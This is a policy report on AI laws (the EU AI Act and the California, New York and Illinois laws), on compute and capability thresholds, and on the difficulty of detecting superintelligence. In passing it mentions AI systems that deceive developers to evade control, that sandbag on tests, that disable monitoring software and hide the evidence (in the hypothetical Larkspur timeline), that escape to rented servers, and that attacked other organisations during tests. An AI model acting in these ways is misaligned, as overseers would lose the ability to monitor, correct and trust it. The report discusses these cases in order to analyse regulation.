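### Uses the EU bans or calls high-risk

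The AI Act bans certain practices however simple or advanced the software is. These include social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying photographs from the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

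It also bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that buys a program to guess from webcam images whether call-centre staff are bored breaks this ban, even if the program is crude and usually wrong. A superintelligence that did nothing on the list of banned practices would not fall under these bans.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to produce such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and that users can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce them without major technical changes. The ability to produce such images isn't enough on its own, because many general image generators could do so. The red-lines campaign listed sexual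 images of children among its examples, so that line is now binding law in the EU. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

"High-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants and deciding who gets a loan, are legal, but providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, delayed them (Lewis Silkin, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). Until then, a company can sell a hiring tool in the EU without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the tool doesn't break one of the bans.

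### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Providers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which it does if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Like the term "frontier model", this definition compares a model with other AI models, not with people.

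Because capabilities are hard to compare, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as training methods improve. If somebody trained a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could still apply these rules to it.

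The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at the same figure, 10^25. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses it must:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies can follow it or show that they comply another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. The code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code connects loss of control with models that copy or improve themselves, so it covers much of what people fear from superintelligence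 without requiring anyone to decide whether a model is superintelligent.

It is less clear how much of this applies before a model reaches the market. The AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point, except testing in real-world conditions. Yet the duty to reduce systemic risks explicitly covers risks from a model's development. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will have high-impact capabilities, and it may learn this before training begins.

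The two sets of provisions are easiest to reconcile for a company that plans to sell its model in the EU, because it will eventually have to account for the model's development. They leave a gap for a company that never sells its model. A laboratory in California could pursue recursive self-improvement by training a model and using it only to design the next one, then argue that the Act never applied.

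### Compute and revenue in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses a higher compute threshold and adds a test of the developer's size. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must do considerably more.

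Its main additional duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. This last duty partly covers laboratories that never sell their models, which the EU's rules might miss.

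SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
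3. evade the control of its developer or user

The third item concerns the same danger as the campaign against superintelligence, but the damage threshold still applies. A model that escaped to rented servers and cost their owners $10 million would have evaded control but caused only 1% of the required damage. The definition also leaves out harms that do not injure people or damage property. A superintelligence that made most workers unemployable would not count, although the Statement on Superintelligence lists economic obsolescence among its concerns.

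SB 53's list of reportable incidents includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which resembles the fifth red line that scientists agreed on in Beijing. But the deception must increase catastrophic risk, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Nobody appears to have died in the July attack on Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably well below $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to California only if the agents had deceived it in this way. The law seems designed for disasters and deception, and it may not cover an attack that causes limited damage without deceiving the developer.

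The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of these definitions almost word for word. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement that names their owners, and share the cost of the office that supervises them.

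Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The duty starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law begins to take effect. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which is not quite the same as checking whether its model is safe. If a company's framework sets a lax threshold and the company observes it, the audit may find nothing wrong.

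The three laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A company that sells one model nationwide will probably find it easiest to meet the strictest version of each rule.

### Rules for a type of service

China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since July 2026, apply based on how a service presents itself. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Providers would have had to tell users they were dealing with AI and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Coverage under the draft did not depend on capability, so it would have included a crude companion chatbot but not a superintelligence that only proved theorems.

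New York uses a similar trigger. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that since 2025 the state has required operators of AI companions to remind users that they are talking to a bot and to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts. Another law, in force from June 2027, will restrict emotionally manipulative chatbot responses to children. The EU code also lists manipulation as a systemic risk, but that list applies to the most capable models. A compute threshold would be the wrong trigger for this problem because a weak model can also harm a lonely teenager.

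### The federal test that nobody has to take

The US government imposes no comparable duties on developers, but the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does use a trigger based on a model's abilities. Under that order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may, but don't have to, ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

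The order tells agencies to design this process, but they may not treat its section on frontier models as permission to create mandatory licensing. The order doesn't mention superintelligence. The tests are classified, so the public may have no way to check how the agency applies its threshold. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told the Associated Press (Newsday, 2026) that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with.

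### The duties side by side

The table simplifies each law to its main trigger and duties. Its last row covers the proposed bans in the United States and Britain.

| Instrument | Trigger | What must be done | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans | a listed practice, e.g. social scoring | avoid the practice | national authorities and the EU's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover | yes, the newest since 2 December 2026 |
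| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | a listed use, e.g. hiring, or use in certain products | manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
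| California, SB 53 | over 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million | yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | same as California | similar, plus registration and a 72-hour deadline | Attorney General and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million | from January 2027 |
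| Illinois, SB 315 | large frontier developers | similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General | civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations | from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| China, human-like interaction | a service that imitates a human personality | under the draft, disclose that it is AI and prompt breaks | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | under the draft, suspension of the service | yes, since July 2026 |
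| US order of June 2026 | advanced cyber capability, on classified tests | nothing, though companies may offer early access | nobody | none | yes, but it binds only agencies |
| Proposed superintelligence bans | superintelligence or a precursor | do not develop it | a new department (US) or the courts (UK) | prison, dissolution (US) or fines (UK) | no |

### One model's path through the rules

An imaginary company, Larkspur, shows how the duties fit together. It is based in San Francisco, had revenue of $2 billion in 2025, and plans to sell a new general-purpose model in Europe and across the United States. Training will take 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 30 times the EU's threshold and three times California's. If training runs at a steady rate for 120 days, Larkspur will pass 10^25 FLOP after four days and 10^26 after forty.

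- 20 July 2026: Larkspur approves the training run. It now knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the cautious course is to notify the European Commission by 3 August.
- 1 August: Training begins. California's law treats Larkspur as a frontier developer at once, because it has started a run in which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.
- 10 September: The run passes 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model in California. Larkspur needs a published framework that covers it. If staff start using an early version, Larkspur must include the risks in its regular summaries to the state.
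- 29 November: Training ends. None of these laws required Larkspur to ask permission to start or finish it.
- 15 December: Larkspur releases the model. It publishes its transparency report in California, including a summary of its risk assessments. For the EU it must already have appointed a representative there, and it needs its technical documentation, summary of training content, safety tests and security measures. If the product generates images, it also needs safeguards against the material banned on 2 December.
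- 1 January 2027: New York's law takes effect. Larkspur must have registered and disclosed its owners. Its first Illinois duties, on disclosure and whistleblowers, start the same day.
- March 2027: Engineers find that the model, while writing code for the company, has been switching off monitoring software and hiding the evidence. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, Larkspur has 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. If lives are in immediate danger, both states allow only 24 hours to inform a suitable authority. Larkspur must also report the incident in the EU without undue delay if it counts as serious there.
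- 2 December 2027: If Larkspur sells a stand-alone tool that ranks job applicants in the EU, the high-risk duties begin. Its first Illinois audit obligation follows a month later.

Small changes to Larkspur would remove many of these duties. If its revenue were $400 million, it would not need a framework, a registration or an audit in the United States, but its EU duties would stay the same. If it had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP for training, it would face the EU's systemic-risk rules but none of the three states' frontier laws. California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, but they acknowledged in the law's findings that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too.

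Larkspur's duties would also be much the same if the model turned out to be superintelligent. The company would have more risks to assess and more to report, and the EU might restrict sales. But no rule in this sequence would require Larkspur to stop training because the model had surpassed human beings.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has done the most, although its enforcement is at an early stage. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory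 Powers* gives 29 August.

One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. A request does not mean a company has broken the law, but if its answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the company's model.

The Commission contacted companies including OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked other organisations during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The attacks are a useful test of the AI Act because they happened before any customer was using the systems in that way. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell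 it. The Act contains no such rule. Whether OpenAI could lawfully release Astra in the EU, for example, depends on the adequacy of its safeguards, not on its Critical rating for cybersecurity.

On the day the new bans on sexual images began to apply, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers the platforms that distribute such apps. Several older laws like this one can apply to AI, whatever the system is called.

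California's record is harder for outsiders to judge. The state keeps incident reports confidential, and its first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out whether companies comply. That is a serious weakness for internal testing, where journalists see little and employees may risk their careers by speaking. SB 53's whistleblower protections help, but the law requires no outside audit.

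New York is preparing more visibly. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the state has opened a registration portal and that its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit in November to lead enforcement. The state is also funding a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models and help review companies' frameworks. An office with its own experts would be better able to recognise a weak framework than one that only files what companies submit.

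### Disclosure without a stopping point

Critics object that these laws make companies describe a danger but don't set a level at which they must stop. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) likewise finds that the rules in California and New York, and parts of the EU's, generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks. The criticism is largely right for California and New York, because large developers there must publish their thresholds but the state doesn't choose them.

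New York nearly had a stronger rule. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required third-party audits. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December still prohibited such deployments, according to a summary of the State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The 2026 replacement contains neither the prohibition nor the audits. It bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but a company can comply by filing the statement and paying its share of the costs.

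Similarly, California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). In both states, disclosure was what legislators could get a governor to accept, so its passage doesn't show that they thought it was enough.

Disclosure laws can still indirectly force a company to halt development. California and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York's penalties explicitly cover a failure to do so. If a company's framework says it will halt development at some level of capability, breaking that voluntary commitment would be illegal, even though no legislator defined the level. OpenAI's framework requires a halt for models that reach its Critical level.

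Both states let a developer change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule doesn't prevent a developer from raising a threshold just before a model would cross it. The public would learn of the change and could object, but the model might already be on sale.

The fines are also small for companies of this size. A large frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. For Larkspur it would be 0.05%. The EU's maximum of 3%, by contrast, would cost Larkspur up to $60 million, which is enough to affect a decision about when to release a model.

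EU law also requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market. Companies that sign the code of practice promise to proceed only if they judge the remaining risks acceptable, but they set the criteria for that judgement themselves, much as they did under the Seoul commitments.

Legislators could reasonably wait before setting a fixed level, because a wrong number in a statute could take years to correct, and incident reports and risk assessments would give them better evidence. This argument is weaker if the first serious loss of control is also the last chance to respond, since a report filed within 72 hours would then be of little use.

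The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in June 2026, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The power to suspend would not depend on a level fixed in advance. The Secretary would have to recognise the danger while the model was still in training, but would not have to decide whether the model was superintelligent. Much of the evidence would come from the developer's own incident reports and safety assessments, which the bill would also require.

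## Could anyone tell that a system had reached superintelligence?

The FRONTIER Act would leave the Secretary of Commerce to recognise a dangerous model during training. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence would be harder, because an official would have to recognise that a model was about to surpass human beings and stop the work before it did. A system just short of superintelligence would not be easy to recognise, though one far beyond human ability might be, because it would solve problems that had defeated whole professions. In September 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether a newly released model had reached even AGI, a lower bar.

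### The timing problem

A short argument shows why enforcement would be hard:

1. A ban on developing superintelligence has to stop the developer before the system exists.
2. A test can only measure a system that exists.
3. Testing the banned system therefore comes too late. An official needs either a forecast of what a system will be able to do, or a proxy, meaning something measurable that tends to come before superintelligence.

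Whether a ban on superintelligence must be enforced before anyone builds such a system depends on what people fear. The law usually punishes after the event. Police arrest a forger once there are forged notes, and the prospect of prison deters most other people. The ban could work the same way if the authorities could seize a finished system and delete it. People who think that nobody could control such a system reject this, because there might be no authority left to punish the offence. Even a ban enforced afterwards would require developers to predict which training runs would break the law, since the threat of punishment couldn't deter them otherwise.

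The second premise is true, but training takes weeks or months, and developers can test unfinished versions during that time. If ability grows steadily, frequent tests would give some warning. But ability can rise after training, when somebody connects the model to better software, and a capable model might do badly on a test on purpose. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI added that the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

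Officials would also need the power to test systems early. American review before release is voluntary, and the EU can evaluate a model only once it is on the market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). That is too late to enforce a ban on development.

The strictest definition of superintelligence, from Genewein and colleagues, would make even a late test impractical, because checking directly whether a system met it would mean hiring tens of thousands of experts and waiting ten years. In practice, testers use much shorter tests and then argue about what the scores mean.

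### One model, two scores

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, Fried reported. OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters" and that Astra met only one or two points of a ten-point definition he had shared.

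Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models) from the non-profit ARC Prize. It puts a model into simple game-like environments that the model has never seen, with no instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal, then reach the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ mainly because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations.

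The reasoning setting also affected scores, but more reasoning didn't always raise them. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with reasoning set to "low" and 35.2% with it set to "none". With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at "none".

The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the benchmark using that harness. An official enforcing a ban would care more about the higher score, because a company that built a dangerous system would run it with the best software it had.

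But if the highest score counts, a model can cross a legal line without further training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, jumped in July when the company let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. The phrase "can easily be modified", which Sanders and Casar dropped from their definition, would have covered this kind of change.

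Many journalists also mixed up the two harnesses, comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. On the same harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, not thirteen. That is still a very large improvement, and ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step change.

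Even a perfect score on ARC Prize's games would not show superintelligence. ARC Prize set its human baseline with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people can solve every game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. So it outperformed ordinary people at these games, but under most definitions a superintelligence must outperform the best people at nearly everything. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

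### Measuring ability in hours

METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no top score, which looks better suited to a level of ability that no system has reached. It asks how long a task can be before an AI agent fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Staff first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then run the agent on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

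P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's "50% time horizon", h, is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If an agent completes most of those, the curve of its success rate falls to 50% at a task length beyond those METR has, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move that point a long way.

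The estimates of how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them could reduce the horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, but it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. A measured horizon of 16 hours might therefore be about 11 hours after correction, or as little as 6.4.

A model's horizon also varies widely with the kind of work. Most of METR's original tasks involved software and research. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) reported similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes for screen work. The gap may have narrowed since, because newer models operate computers much better. A legislator who wanted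 to ban superintelligence at "nearly all" tasks would still have to decide which horizon counts.

The trend in horizons could at least support a forecast. Suppose a bill set its limit at about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, a system would reach the limit in 28 months, and if it doubled every seven months, in just over four years. A government could use such a forecast to decide when a regulator needs to be ready, but it could hardly prove in court that a particular training run was about to break the law.

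The method would also fail before systems reached superintelligence. It measures a task by how long a person needs to do it, so it cannot measure tasks that no person can do.

### An exam for general intelligence

A test of superintelligence has to cover a wide range of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose more than thirty authors include Marcus, proposes a way to do that for AGI. It counts a system as AGI if the range and level of its mental abilities at least match those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of results on human intelligence tests.

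The list has ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The table by Hendrycks and colleagues stops at GPT-5, and newer models would presumably score higher.

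Taking the list from an existing theory makes the score harder to manipulate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that once a company has seen the results, it cannot drop the abilities its model lacks without openly revising the definition. The same paper objects that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether a system must show its abilities unprompted. Their definition therefore leaves unclear whether a chatbot that does everything well when asked, but never acts on its own, would count as AGI.

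Other critics object to how the score combines the abilities. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories. The speed adds nine points to its total, although a system that forgets everything new is arguably not generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. With this mean, GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57% on the same test results.

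Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kinds of task that a system must solve instead of fixing a set of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available. That prevents a company from training its model on the answers, but two assessors could reach different scores, which would make the results awkward to use in court.

The largest problem for a ban is that the scale stops at human level. A system that only equalled a well-educated adult would score 100%, and so would a superintelligence. GPT-5 has already reached the maximum for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems no human could prove would gain no points for it. Legislators could use the score as an early warning, for example by requiring closer supervision at 80%, but they could not use it to identify superintelligence.

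### How good a proxy is computing power?

Because of these difficulties, drafters often use training compute instead. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would begin at 10^25 FLOP, and California uses a threshold of 10^26. Training GPT-4, an obsolete model that nobody considers superintelligent, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though OpenAI has not published the figure. That is above the bill's threshold but below California's. Neither threshold is an estimate of how much compute superintelligence would take, because nobody has a reliable one.

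Today's largest training runs pass both thresholds early. Fried reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs, in its largest run ever. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second without pause, such a run would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in less than twelve days. Real training is slower, but it would still pass both thresholds early. A regulator can use the thresholds to identify which companies to watch, but they provide no further information during the rest of the run, when the model becomes most capable.

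Better training methods also change what a fixed line catches. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The middle figure is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year, close to Genewein and colleagues' estimate of three. If H is the halving time in months, then after t years a run of C operations achieves what would take this many today:

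C × 2^(12t / H)

The table applies this to a line of 10^25 after three years.

| Halving time | Gain per year | What a run of 10^25 would match, in today's FLOP | Where the line would have to be to catch the same systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.5 × 10^27 | 6.8 × 10^22 |

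The Sanders and Casar bill would have the secretary adjust the line every year, which would require knowing how fast methods were improving. If the secretary assumed eight months and the true figure was five, the line would be about 6.5 times too high after three years and would miss systems that Congress meant to cover. If the true figure was 14 months, the line would be almost four times too low, and smaller developers would need permission for work that Congress had not meant to stop. The estimates also describe past progress, and progress might speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

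Training compute also doesn't account for changes made to a system after training. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the same training run, so a compute threshold would not distinguish between the two versions.

### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI faced these problems with billions of dollars at stake, because for years their partnership depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Willison (2026) reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Anything that counted as AGI would be outside Microsoft's licence.

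At first, according to VentureBeat, the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board were to decide whether the company had "attained AGI", using the charter's test of economically valuable work. OpenAI had a financial interest in the answer, because declaring AGI would free its best technology from the licence.

The definition was also hard to apply. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, called the clause "neither concrete nor easily observable". It asked whether anyone could measure economically valuable work if the system had not been released, or if legal and ethical objections slowed its use. For example, an AI doctor might be better than every human doctor and still earn nothing because regulators had not approved it.

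A 2023 agreement reportedly used a number instead. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Because the clause depended on the ability to generate profits rather than on profits already earned, somebody would still have had to make a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence, since it depends on how much competition a system faces and whether its owner charges for it.

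In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 even if OpenAI achieved AGI, so less now depended on whether OpenAI declared it.

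The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer end the payments by its own decision. But Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was still unclear how the panel would work and which definition of AGI it would use. The revision also used compute as a proxy for AGI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, compute thresholds would apply to Microsoft's models.

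Both companies confirmed in February 2026 that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they dropped the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced that, under the agreement of 27 April, its payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" and up to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. A date and a cap replaced it, so neither company needs a panel to decide when the payments end.

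In September, reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). If the October terms had still applied, a formal declaration could have started a process to end the revenue payments, and he would presumably have chosen his words more carefully.

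The companies wanted more predictability for commercial reasons, and nobody tested the panel, so the episode does not prove that experts could not have done the job. It is still a warning to legislators that two companies with excellent lawyers, strong incentives and access to the technology preferred a fixed date to a definition of AGI. A government that wanted to ban superintelligence could not rely on a fixed date, because nobody knows when superintelligence would arrive.

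The incentives would also be different under a ban. OpenAI would have benefited from declaring AGI, so the contract needed someone to check for premature claims. A developer under a ban would lose its business by admitting that it had superintelligence, so it would have a strong incentive to deny it, and the ban could not rely on the developer to declare it.

### What would a workable trigger need?

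A trigger for a ban should meet three conditions. Developers and officials should be able to observe it before anyone takes the dangerous step. It should be hard to evade, so that a company cannot technically stay below the threshold while building much the same thing. And the ban should name the body that decides whether the trigger has been met, which should be able to open an inquiry without waiting for the developer.

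| Trigger | Observable in advance? | Hard to game? | Could a named body decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | partly, on unfinished versions | no, if the developer runs them | yes, with its own testers and early access |
| Training compute | yes | partly, with chip tracking and regular revision | yes, most easily |
| Limits on automated AI research | yes, because a company chooses to start it | no, if token human approval is enough | only with inspectors inside the company |

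Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, but a ban would change how companies approach them. Companies now compete for high scores, so the people who run benchmarks mostly guard against inflated ones. Under a ban, a company near the limit would want a low score. It could leave useful settings switched off, test with poor software, or postpone the last round of training. In July OpenAI explained publicly how it had tripled Sol's score. If a higher score could have led to a shutdown, OpenAI might have kept the method to itself. The named body would therefore need to run the tests itself and search for the settings that bring out a model's full ability.

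Training compute is the easiest measure to observe but the least closely connected to superintelligence. A company could also stay under a compute threshold by splitting a project into several smaller runs, unless the law adds together all the training that contributes to one model. Compute works better for deciding who has to submit to tests than for deciding what to ban.

Limits on automated research restrict an activity, so officials don't have to measure the intelligence of a system that doesn't exist yet. A company knows when it gives AI agents a research project. But automation tends to arrive in small steps. Fried reported that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training for the first time with Astra, and that people were still involved. ARC Prize is only now exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement. A legislator could start with something inspectors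 can count, such as how many experiments AI agents design and run before a person reviews the results. That person would have to actually examine the results, just as clicking "approve" should not be enough to satisfy ControlAI's bill.

A sensible law could combine the three. A company whose training run passed 10^25 FLOP might have to admit testers, who would examine the model at that point and again each time the training compute doubled. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have a first test at the line and four more during training. If the testers found a dangerous level of ability, or inspectors found AI agents running research without proper review, the named body could stop the run without anyone having to establish that the model was superintelligent.

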